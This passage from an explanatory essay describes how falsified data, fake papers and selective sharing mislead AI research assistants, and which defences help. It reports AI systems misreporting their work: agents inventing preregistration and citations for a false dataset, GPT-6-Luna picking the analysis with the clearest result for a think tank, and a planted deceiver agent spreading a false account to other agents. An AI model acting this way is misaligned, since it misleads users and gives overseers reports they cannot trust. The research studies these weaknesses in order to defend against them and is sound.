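The results also varied by topic, with false findings appearing without a caveat in 36 percent of runs on self-driving cars and 69 percent of runs on generative AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that some requests about self-driving cars included an instruction to consider problems in the data, such as different rules for reporting accidents. The question about motivation is new and the published findings are mixed, so the agents may have had less knowledge to check the data against. Because the requests differed in both wording and subject, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

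Asking for a critical analysis reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61 percent with the neutral request to 27 percent. With the critical request, the agents downloaded the false dataset less often and more often set it aside as unsuited to the question. Some agents avoided the dataset only because their search terms were too broad or too narrow to find it. The improvement did not come from agents getting better at recognising false data. They flagged a problem in 3 percent of runs with the neutral request and 6 percent with the critical one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

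Unlike the propagandist in the models, the one in this experiment fabricates evidence. One false dataset could lead many honest scientists to publish the same false finding at their own expense, and readers might then count their papers as independent evidence.

### Why finding the genuine data didn't always help

The genuine data were still available, and the agents sometimes downloaded both versions. In some runs, they relied on the false data because its documentation criticised the methods behind the genuine data, and they repeated this criticism. In other runs, they ignored the genuine data.

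The agents also credited the false data with safeguards they didn't have. In one report, an agent described the false dataset as preregistered, meaning that researchers had published their plans before collecting the data. In another, an agent claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the false dataset, when the paper cited only the genuine one. Agents often explained surprising results by combining real publications with claims from the false documentation, which made the source of the error hard to trace.

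Similarly, the doctors in Holman and Bruner's model stopped trusting honest colleagues once they had accepted the company's figures. New evidence doesn't correct a mistake if the reader uses the mistake to judge that evidence. Gyevnár and colleagues describe these cases from individual runs but don't count them, so we don't know how common they were.

The experiment has other limits. All five topics are socially contested, and agents may know more about what to expect from data in physics or medicine. The researchers also told the agents to start with a search tool built for the experiment, which could have led them to the false data more often. In spot checks without this instruction, the agents still looked for datasets. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, so the rates may differ for current agents. The researchers knew of no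 real attack of this kind. The next section covers the defences they tested.

### A disease that doesn't exist

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it to see whether language models would filter out false information.

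The preprints were easy to recognise as fake. Their lead author was listed at a university that doesn't exist, and his name means roughly "the lying loser". The acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory, and at least one preprint contained the words "this entire paper is made up".

Within weeks, chatbots were describing bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, said the condition affected one person in 90,000.

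Some of these answers came from direct questions about bixonimania, which made the mistake more likely. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested more common problems such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

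An invented disease is an easy subject for false evidence because no honest research on it exists. Anyone who searched for bixonimania in 2024 would have found only the fake papers and posts. In the propaganda models, by contrast, scientists keep producing results that count against the propagandist. The case therefore shows that chatbots repeated an obviously unreliable source, but not that a few fake papers could overturn a well-studied finding.

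The fake research also reached the scientific literature when researchers at a medical institute in India cited one of the preprints in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because they could now find it in a peer-reviewed paper. After *Nature* asked about the paper, *Cureus* retracted it, citing "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server has taken down the two fake studies.

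The chatbots' answers have improved, though not steadily. Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later answered that the disease was real. Chatbots began to correct their answers after the hoax became public. Google said Gemini's earlier answers came from a previous model, and OpenAI said its models had become better at giving accurate medical information.

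Better models may be part of the reason, but chatbots can now also find many articles that explain the hoax. To tell whether their judgement has improved, researchers would need to test them on a false claim that nobody has yet exposed.

### Retracted papers, funding and study design

When a journal retracts a paper, the text often stays online, as persuasive as before. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three openly available models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model, they wrongly said the article had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

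The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 unretracted articles, they made only 28 false claims of retraction. A warning from such a model is therefore worth following up, but its assurance that a paper has not been retracted is weak evidence. If you think a paper has a 10 percent chance of having been retracted, that assurance from the best of the three models should lower your estimate only to about 8 percent.

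A model without internet access can't know about a retraction that happened after its training. An assistant that looks papers up should do better, but only if it checks whether they have been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes two 2025 tests of chatbots. In one, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, and none mentioned the retractions or concerns. In the other, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers. These are older models, and the results may not apply to current ones.

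Assistants can also get references wrong. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, gave five free chatbots the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked each for ten related references per article. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8 percent failed every check: their identifiers and links were wrong or missing, and they did not appear in the original article's reference list. The failure rate ranged from 11 percent for Grok to 79 percent for Gemini. Asking the chatbots to confirm the details did not seem to help.

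Some of the references that failed may have been real papers with the wrong identifiers. The chatbots were also free ones from 2025, but *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the problem persists. Unlike a propagandist's biased sample, invented references don't necessarily favour one side of a debate. They still make biased evidence harder to detect, because readers can't trace a claim back to its source.

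It is fairly easy to test whether assistants notice retractions, because public databases list them. There seems to be much less testing of whether assistants notice that a company paid for a study. The doctors in Holman and Bruner's second model learned to distrust a biased company, but readers can't do that if an assistant summarises a drug trial without naming the funder, even if the rest of the summary is correct.

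The evidence on weak study design is mostly indirect. In the experiment with falsified data, agents sometimes dropped the false dataset because it had not been peer reviewed, but more often because they judged it too small or statistically unsuited to the question. On immigration and birth rates, some agents noticed that the documentation claimed to have found a cause without good evidence, and they criticised it for confusing correlation with causation. But they never asked why someone would make such a claim, or suspected that anyone was trying to mislead them.

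Professional language can also make a false claim harder to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts. The models' safeguards could not reliably separate invented medical claims from true ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language. A propagandist's studies will usually be written that way.

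### When AI agents inform one another

Research systems increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which then rely on each other's reports. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of those reports is false. They built 120 puzzles in which characters move an object from place to place, and asked groups of five agents where it ended up. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out the answer.

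Two of the five agents had seen the final move. Each puzzle had an honest version, in which every agent told the truth, and a version in which one of the two witnesses gave a false account, for example by adding a later move that never happened. The agents exchanged reports, discussed them for three rounds and voted privately. Yan and colleagues ran each group on a single model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5, for a total of 360 honest runs and 360 with a deceiver.

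At least three of the other four agents reached the right answer in 72.5 percent of runs without a deceiver and 14.2 percent of runs with one. In about half of the failures with a deceiver, most of the four voted for the false location. In the rest, they reached no majority or mostly answered that they didn't know. Grok 4.5 had the best results in honest groups and the worst in groups with a deceiver.

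The other three agents mentioned the second witness's true account about as often as the false one, but about 71 percent of their statements supported the false location, compared with about 25 percent for the true one. Discussion raised the share of correct majorities by 11 percentage points in honest groups and the share of false majorities by 16 points in groups with a deceiver.

Some of the agents' mistakes are understandable. If one witness reports a later move, an agent that assumes everyone is honest may reasonably conclude that the other witness missed it. The simulated policy makers make the same mistake when they accept a propagandist's results at face value. The researchers set GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 to low reasoning effort and turned off extended reasoning for DeepSeek, so the agents might have done better with more reasoning.

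The false account did most of its damage even when the deceiver left before the discussion began. In a further test with GPT-5.5, when one witness left without saying anything useful, the remaining four reached the right answer in 93 of 120 puzzles. When that witness gave a false account before leaving, they reached it in only 37, because honest agents had picked up the false account and kept repeating it.

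Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When they joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90 percent, but correct majorities fell too. The observers made the group more cautious without helping it tell which account was true. Such caution could help when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, but it would also suit a company that wanted to delay a decision by keeping people uncertain.

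### Does the shape of the network matter?

In Zollman's models, scientists on a sparse network sometimes reach the truth more often than those on a complete one. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested whether network shape affects language models that exchange opinions. The study used eight openly available models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models have.

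Dhayalkar first measured how each model changed its credence after hearing another agent's. There were 45 claims: 15 true ones, 15 common myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and 15 open questions. The tests combined seven starting credences, seven opinions from the other agent and four ways of wording the message. With controls, this came to 73,080 measurements. The influence of the other agent was

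λ = (new credence − old credence) / (other agent's credence − old credence).

If an agent at 0.50 hears 0.80 and moves to 0.59, it has closed 0.3 of the gap, so λ is 0.3. Standard theories of opinion exchange assume λ lies between 0 and 1, so people move part of the way towards each other. The language models often didn't fit this assumption. Depending on the model, they moved away from the other agent's opinion in 5 to 24 percent of the cases where the two clearly disagreed.

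Many models also tended to drift in one direction regardless of their input. If this drift raises a group's average credence in a false claim by 0.02 each round, a group that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 after 30 rounds without learning anything new.

Dhayalkar then ran 640 groups of 12 real agents on four kinds of network, including rings and complete networks. Changing the network altered a model's average final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model altered it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the earlier measurements, the number and arrangement of links explained almost none of the differences in what groups ended up believing. Groups based on four of the eight models usually came to believe the false claims. The wording of the messages also made a large difference.

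Agents that never gave up a true belief did little to help. When they made up 10 percent of the simulated population, they moved the average credence by at most 0.15. They mainly prevented the others from agreeing.

These results don't contradict Zollman's, because the agents exchanged only opinions, so the network couldn't affect whether anyone kept collecting data.

Network shape can also matter when each agent starts with different information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, analysed agents that each have an independent estimate of some number and combine their estimates through discussion. The group's final answer is a weighted average of the starting estimates. If agent i's estimate has weight q_i, the group has as much information as

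N = 1 / (q_1² + q_2² + … + q_n²)

independent agents with equal weight. When ten agents all have a weight of 0.1, N is 10. When two agents have all the weight between them, N is at most 2, however large the group.

If agents pay equal attention to everyone they are linked to, N approaches (Σdᵢ)² / Σdᵢ², where dᵢ is the number of links agent i has. For ten agents, this gives 10 on a cycle, 8 on a wheel, and 3.6 when nine agents are linked only to a tenth in the centre. Inequality in the number of links didn't matter in Zollman's six-member networks, but it does here, because a well-connected agent's errors count for more.

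If agents instead concentrate on the most prominent source, Liu and colleagues prove that N can stay below 8 no matter how many agents take part. In their tests, language models also shifted from pooling information to following a few sources. A hundred research assistants that all rely on the most cited papers could therefore agree while drawing on very little evidence.

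## How should an AI research assistant weigh the studies it finds?

An AI research assistant that takes every study at face value makes the same mistake as the simulated policy makers, and a propagandist can mislead it in the same way. The models also suggest defences, because each kind of distortion works only on readers who miss something. Selective sharing, for example, depends on readers seeing only part of a field's research. Researchers have tried some of these defences on AI agents. For others, the best evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers have combined conflicting studies for decades.

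### Read the whole field and report totals

Few people have time to read every study in a field, but an assistant might be able to. If it does, and counts each study only once, selective sharing can't change its answer. In the earlier example, 20 scientists each ran a ten-trial study, and B succeeded 55 percent of the time. In a typical round, about ten studies favour B, five favour A and five are ties, with 110 successes in 200 trials. An assistant that reports these totals lets its user compare the five studies favouring A with the rest.

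Presenting one study from each side would hide that proportion. The user would learn as slowly as the audience of the journalist who gave both sides equal space.

If a field is too large to read, the assistant can draw studies at random. Fifty random ten-trial studies would point to the wrong option about 1 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for ten studies. The top search results are a poor substitute for a random sample because people can influence the rankings. Gyevnár and colleagues note that three of the four data-sharing platforms they used count owners' downloads of their own datasets, and that popularity can affect how high a dataset ranks.

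The assistant's choice of papers can also change the answer. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, had a language model write two reviews of research on food systems, using the same prompt and papers from the same collection of 280. The review was mainstream and politically neutral when the model chose the papers, but critical and attentive to power when the researchers chose them. The two selections overlapped by only 20 percent, and nobody had asked the model for either perspective.

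This was a qualitative comparison on one topic, and the researchers' selection of papers wasn't neutral either. But someone who read only one of the reviews couldn't have told how much depended on the selection. An assistant should therefore say which papers it left out and why.

Human reviewers miss studies too. In a position statement for four organisations that publish evidence reviews, Flemyng (2025) cites an estimate that a person who screens abstracts alone has a 13 percent risk of excluding a relevant study. Flemyng suggests that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer.

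### Count independent evidence, not papers

An assistant that reads everything will also find many papers that repeat each other. Suppose m analyses estimate the same quantity, each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of σ² / n. If we set the two equal, we get the formula used earlier for correlated results, with n as the effective number of studies:

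n = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A hundred analyses with a correlation of 0.9 therefore carry the weight of 100 / 90.1, or about 1.1 independent studies.

| Number of analyses | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent studies can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the studies' errors. *Odds Law* (2026) makes the same point about committees. If members' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten independent voters.

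Correcting for correlation can reverse a conclusion. If one analysis would halve the odds of a claim, an assistant that treats a hundred such analyses as independent would halve them a hundred times. If the analyses have a correlation of 0.9, it should divide the odds by only about 2.2 in total. Five independent studies of similar quality supporting the claim would easily outweigh all hundred analyses.

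Papers don't report how strongly their errors correlate with those of other papers, and the correlation varies from pair to pair. An assistant can show how the conclusion changes if the correlation is low or high. The formula also corrects only for repetition, so if someone chose the hundred analyses for their results, the evidence is still biased even when it counts as only 1.1 studies.

A simpler approach is to group papers that use the same data and count each group once. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, already requires reviewers to treat multiple reports of the same study as one study. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* describes a case in which hidden duplicates led a meta-analysis to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23 percent.

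The article also lists signs that papers share data, such as the same trial registration number, overlapping recruitment periods, similar sample sizes, matching eligibility criteria and many of the same authors. Checking every pair among 300 papers takes 44,850 comparisons, which is tedious for people but easy for software.

Different authors can also use the same data, as many did with the NHANES health survey. The review protocol *What is the impact of complex WASH interventions* calls for grouping such papers as one study wherever possible. Text matching won't reliably find these papers, since the AI-written copies that Maupin and colleagues made passed a plagiarism check. Comparing the dataset, factor, outcome and population works better. Papers that follow the same template may also share a flaw in their methods even if their data differ.

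Evidence of overlap between studies is often incomplete. *Gut Microbiome in Sporadic Cerebral Small Vessel Disease* therefore classes overlap between patient groups as probable or potential. It calls groups with no sign of shared patients "provisionally independent", because some patients may still be shared. An assistant could use similar labels instead of labelling every pair of papers "same" or "different".

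*Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* points out that reviewers who remove overlapping studies by keeping only the largest one may lose data on people who appear only in the smaller ones.

Asking several AI models for a verdict has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could not raise that above about 2.6. On two of three language tests, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

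### Small studies and missing ones

An assistant should give larger studies more weight, but this alone won't stop a propagandist who splits data into small studies. The simulated policy makers weigh evidence by the number of trials, and 26 unfavourable ten-trial studies still mislead them if the propagandist has hidden the other 74.

Preregistration can reveal the hidden studies, because researchers publish their plans before they know the results. Suppose all 100 of the propagandist's studies are in a public register, and the assistant knows that the propagandist publishes every unfavourable result. About 50 studies should have come out against B if it were worse, compared with about 26 if it is better. Finding exactly 26 published studies should multiply the odds that B is better by about 250,000, even though every one of them reports more failures than successes.

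A propagandist would prefer not to register studies, so the assistant has to give unregistered studies less weight, which also penalises many honest ones. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) examined 95 randomised trials from Cochrane reviews and found that 56 percent failed or possibly failed a check for registration in advance.

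Preregistration is also less useful for re-analyses of public data, because someone can run a hundred analyses in private, choose one and then register it as a plan. This is one reason Spick and colleagues want the owners of some datasets to approve each use.

A minimum study size is another option, because a propagandist gains far less from hundred-trial studies than from ten-trial ones. But a minimum of 100 participants would exclude more than half of the studies that Wilkinson and colleagues examined, which had a median of 71 participants, and it might exclude every study of a rare disease. The assistant could instead report the result with and without the small studies, so that the user can see whether the conclusion depends on them.

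### Check where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where a study or dataset came from, who made it and what they did to it. Gyevnár and colleagues found in their first experiment that falsified data led agents to false findings in about half of the runs. They then tested two defences. One was a "scientist persona", an instruction to be honest, statistically rigorous and critical. The other combined this persona with an audit of each dataset.

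In the five-part audit, the agent looked for credible papers that cited the dataset, checked signs of popularity such as downloads, searched for statistical anomalies, compared the dataset with related ones, and considered whether someone had manipulated it. The researchers ran each condition 150 times, using the short, neutral requests that had left agents most vulnerable.

| Outcome | No defence | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
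|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false data | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| False findings got through, with or without a caveat | 77% | 55% | 9% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8% | 31% | 77% |

False findings appeared without a caveat in 16.7 percent of runs with the persona and in none of the 150 runs with the audit, though the true rate with the audit could still be as high as about 2 percent. Agents with the audit used the false data in 40 percent of runs, but in most of these they either kept the false findings out of the report or recognised the manipulation.

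The audit also made agents more likely to identify deliberate manipulation, which they did in 59 percent of runs, compared with 14 percent with the persona alone. In the other runs where they flagged a problem, they blamed an honest error.

Comparison with related datasets had the strongest influence on the agents' overall risk ratings, with an odds ratio of about 648. Statistical anomalies came next, at 145, followed by citing papers at 33 and signs of popularity at 30. These ratios measure how much a worse score on a check raised the odds of a high-risk rating, not how accurate the check was.

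The two most influential checks examine the data themselves, which helps because signs of trust are easy to fake. For example, a propagandist can create accounts to recommend a dataset. But comparing a dataset with related data only works if related data exist, so it would have been little help with the invented disease bixonimania. Gyevnár and colleagues also didn't test the audit against a propagandist who designs false data to pass it. They suggest that trusted third parties could certify that a dataset is real.

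The audit led to wrong advice against using genuine datasets in three cases (2 percent), because those datasets contained real anomalies. Pooling several agents' results catches more false data but may also cause more false alarms. Flagging a dataset when any of the three agents detected a problem raised detection with the audit by about 19 percentage points. If three agents each independently raised false alarms 2 percent of the time, a genuine dataset would have about a 6 percent chance of being rejected.

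None of this helps against selective sharing, because a real study that a propagandist has picked for its result can pass all five checks.

### Trace funding and retractions

An assistant that knows who paid for each study can pool all the results from one company and compare them with everyone else's. As the example of the biased drug company showed, this can reveal a bias too small to notice in any single study. Pooling also stops a company from gaining extra influence by publishing under many names, as long as the papers disclose the funding. But 40 percent of the trials that Wilkinson and colleagues examined failed or possibly failed the check for a reported funding source.

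Company funding doesn't make a result wrong, so the assistant shouldn't simply discard industry-funded studies. It can report the overall result with and without them and say how much the two results differ. This would help reveal the effects of industrial selection.

The assistant should check every study against a current retraction database, since Thelwall found that language models' memory of retractions is unreliable. But journals may take years to retract a paper, and many unreliable papers are never retracted.

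Wilkinson and colleagues tried to identify such trials directly. They applied 72 checks, including whether the results were plausible, whether the researchers could have recruited patients that quickly, and whether any text came from other papers. They had some concerns about the authenticity of 25 percent of the trials and serious concerns about another 6 percent.

Removing all of these suspect trials left 22 percent of the meta-analyses with no trials, though more than half of those had contained only one to begin with. In the rest, the estimates mainly became less precise, and no result gained or lost statistical significance.

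The checks also took more than three hours for 42 percent of the trials. Some trials may have failed a statistical check only because the authors had rounded their published figures. The researchers considered it impractical to look for tables copied from other papers, though software could do this.

The concerns showed no clear relationship to the usual ratings of risk of bias or certainty of evidence. A fabricated trial can describe an excellent design, so an assistant can't rely on quality ratings to tell whether a study is genuine. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* describes INSPECT-SR, the tool that came out of this project. Reviewers can use it to judge whether a trial is trustworthy without proof of wrongdoing.

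### Verify claims of consensus

People often ask what most scientists think, and a propagandist may want them to believe that experts disagree. A handful of papers gives an assistant little basis for answering.

In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 718 claims from molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. One claim was that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. The researchers took the correct answers from five databases that experts maintain. The systems could also answer that they were uncertain.

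On 406 of the biological claims, a language model agreed with the databases 60 percent of the time after reading one expert-selected abstract. When it read five abstracts from a search instead, agreement fell to 52 percent. The model tended to reject a claim if it found no explicit support in the few abstracts it had. An assistant therefore needs to distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it.

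Agents that searched repeatedly did better. The researchers' agent, ProClaim, agreed with the databases on 73 percent of all the claims, compared with 68 percent for both Claude Code and Codex. ProClaim saves each relevant fact in a separate file, along with its source and a note on whether it supports the claim. A small trained model helps it decide when it has enough evidence.

Keeping this record of facts and sources seems to help. On a sample of 200 claims, a language model agreed with the databases 77 percent of the time when it read ProClaim's recorded facts, 65 percent when it read the abstracts of the same papers, and 70 percent when it read their full texts where available. The record also makes it easier for a user to check where an answer came from.

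Agreement scores can make a cautious system look worse than guessing. On the nuclear physics claims, Claude Code agreed with the database 22 percent of the time, while random answers agreed 34 percent of the time. But Claude Code marked 65 percent of the claims "uncertain" and was right on roughly 63 percent of the rest. ProClaim gave a definite answer on more of the claims and was right on about 81 percent of those.

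These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may do better. More importantly, nobody had planted misleading papers, so the experiment shows how well agents can identify a consensus in the ordinary literature but not how well they would resist an attempt to distort it.

A real consensus can also be wrong, as it was about stomach ulcers. The assistant should report what specialists believe separately from how much independent evidence supports those beliefs.

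### How existing standards compare

Systematic reviewers already follow several of these practices. They search for all the evidence on a question, combine reports of the same study and assess the quality of each study. The position statement by Flemyng and colleagues at the four organisations adds rules for AI. People must oversee the AI, and reviewers remain responsible for the result and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. They should name the tool and its version, give evidence that it works for the task, and disclose any financial interest they have in it.

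The statement also asks developers to publish evaluations of their tools and explain the tools' limitations. Flemyng has presented a framework for choosing a tool that covers its purpose, training and testing data, accuracy, ease of use and transparency. An assistant that faces a propagandist needs both this kind of check on the tool itself and a check like INSPECT-SR on the studies it reads.

The standards also assume that a team of trained reviewers will check the output. Someone who asks an assistant a quick question usually can't check it that way. Lahlou and colleagues point out that users need to know a field well to notice what an AI-written review has missed, but they gain that knowledge by reading the literature the AI was supposed to read for them. An assistant can help by showing what it searched for, which studies it excluded and how it grouped studies, though this won't fully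 replace expertise.

### When distrust splits a community

Giving some studies less weight can also do harm. O'Connor and Weatherall illustrate this with research on Lyme disease. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most disagree and cite randomised trials that found no benefit. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same papers, but each distrusts the other's evidence.

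In their model of polarisation, every scientist sees every result. When a result comes from a colleague, the scientist moves only part of the way towards the credence that Bayes' rule would give. The fraction is

1 − μ × (the gap between the two scientists' credences),

or zero if this is negative. The number μ sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement.

Suppose μ is 2 and the possible success rates for B are 60 and 40 percent. One scientist has a credence of 0.6, tests B ten times and sees seven successes, which raises her credence to 0.88. A colleague with a credence of 0.2 hears the result. Bayes' rule would raise his credence to 0.56, but he moves only a fifth of the way, to 0.27. The gap between their credences has grown from 0.4 to 0.61, so he now ignores everything she reports. Since he doesn't test B himself, he has no other way to discover his mistake.

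Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40 percent of runs ended in agreement on the true theory, 10 percent in agreement on the false one, and 50 percent in lasting polarisation. These shares depend on which settings they included. When μ was 1, the scientists always reached agreement, but took two to three times as long as scientists who trusted everyone equally. Greater distrust left more scientists with the false belief. The outcome was usually worse still when scientists shifted their beliefs away from the results of colleagues they strongly distrusted.

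An assistant could cause the same split if it trusted studies more when they matched its current conclusion or its user's opinion. Reading more papers wouldn't prevent this, because the simulated scientists split even though they saw all the evidence. The assistant should judge a study by its data, methods and provenance before considering which side it supports.

This rule is hard to follow because an honest dataset with a surprising result could look suspicious in the most influential part of the provenance audit, which compares a dataset with others on the same topic. When a dataset disagrees with the others, the assistant should investigate, and reduce the study's weight only if it finds a problem.

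O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists could more safely distrust sources whose results persistently differ from most others. They didn't simulate this rule, and a propagandist publishing under many names could make honest scientists look like the exception. An assistant using this rule would have to group sources that share funding or data before working out what most of them found.

They also propose that a neutral group could review the evidence on Lyme disease for both sides. An AI assistant in this role might not be neutral, because people can choose what evidence it considers. Supporters of the climate paper by Grok 3 presented the AI as neutral, even though its co-authors had chosen evidence for it to consider.

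### Newcomers, dissenters and the people who set the weights

Many signs of trustworthiness favour researchers who already have a reputation. The 72 checks that Wilkinson and colleagues tested included the country where a trial took place and whether any professor among the authors had no other publications. These details may help identify fabricated trials, but they could also count against honest researchers in poorer countries or at the start of their careers. In Kuhle's model, readers with too little time to check papers ignore unknown authors. An assistant can check papers faster, so it has less reason to rely on reputation instead.

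Dissenters face a similar problem. Lahlou and colleagues found that the language model favoured mainstream work, while the researchers chose more papers from outside the dominant Western research community. If an assistant in the early 1980s had given most weight to the established literature, it would have told doctors that bacteria don't cause ulcers. It could have avoided some of the harm by also describing the minority view, the evidence for it and a new study that might settle the question.

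Whoever chooses the weights also gains power. A rule that favours large, preregistered trials, for example, helps organisations that can afford to run them, including drug companies. Flemyng warns that commercial interests often drive the development of AI tools, which are often opaque about their limitations. If one assistant serves millions of people, a small change in its weights could shift what all of them believe.

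Publishing the weights would let outsiders check them, but it would also show propagandists which features to imitate. Letting users set their own weights would spread the power more widely, but a user could then try different weights until the assistant gave the answer they wanted, which is another form of specification search. Lahlou and colleagues also found that the language model tended to go further in whatever direction the user seemed to want. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to fix a few sets of weights before it sees the results, publish them and report how the answer changes between them.

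## How should an AI research assistant report the analyses it runs?

An AI research assistant that analyses data produces evidence, so a propagandist could use it for biased production. Checking the final report doesn't prevent this. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs, and the agents reached opposing conclusions. Most of their reports still passed review, because each described a reasonable analysis. To judge such a report, a reader needs to know what the other reasonable analyses would have found.

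### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this called the m-value, short for multiverse value. It is the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data, picked at random, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If t is the reported result and T is the result of the randomly picked analysis, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t).

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

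An m-value describes how results would vary if we chose a new analysis of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how they would vary if we drew new data and kept the same analysis.

Suppose a drinks company reports that its product lowers blood pressure, with a Z statistic of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.016. Agents then run 200 reasonable analyses of the same data. If only three of them give a Z of −2.4 or lower, m is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03, and the company's result is unusual. If 60 of them do, m is 0.6 and the result is typical, though the p-value is still 0.016.

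A high m-value doesn't show that a result is true. If the dataset lacks an important variable, every reasonable analysis of it may be wrong in the same direction.

### Agentic Bootstrap

Researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, so m-values used to be very hard to estimate. Miao and colleagues' method, Agentic Bootstrap, has AI agents generate the alternatives:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, and of one with no stated belief.
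2. Several agents take on each description, analyse the data and log every specification they try.
3. An AI reviewer removes specifications with serious errors.
4. The researchers find where the reported result falls among the specifications that remain.

Sixty agents produced about 6,000 specifications to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and 4,392 passed review. Of these, 71 percent linked immigration to lower support. The median estimate was a fall of 0.17 percentage points for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The middle 95 percent of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than chance variation in the data.

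Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. If these had been typical of the agents' specifications, about 5 percent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among the statistically significant human results, the share was 40 percent. Significant results tend to be more extreme, so it is fairer to compare that 40 percent with the share among the agents' own significant results, which was 16.7 percent.

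The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. But about a fifth of the human specifications used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and some of these may look extreme only for that reason.

The m-value can also miss selection. In this example, it falls below 0.05 only if Z is below −5.3 or above 2.9. Z values of −2.5 and 2.5 are both statistically significant, but neither would look suspicious. Propagandists on both sides could therefore publish significant results with acceptable m-values, so an assistant should also show the full range of results.

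### Rerunning the agent on resampled data

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether an agent chose its analysis because of the result. We can erase an agent's memory and have it start again with slightly different data, which we can't do with a human analyst.

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u. The researchers draw many random subsets of the data and run the agent's code on each. They call a subset favourable if the code gives a p-value of u or lower. They then give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and one subset each, and count how many choose the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is

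u × a / [u × a + (1 − u) × b],

where a is the share of agents that choose the analysis again on favourable subsets, and b is the share on the other subsets. If a and b are equal, the p-value stays the same. If a is larger, the p-value rises.

In one test, a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and welfare. GPT-6-Luna ran the same statistical model on six measures of support and got a negative estimate each time. It reported the result for support for the unemployed, which had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123).

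The researchers reran the agent on random subsets of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 other subsets. These rates give a = 0.158 and b = 0.064. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, which is still significant but weaker than the agent reported.

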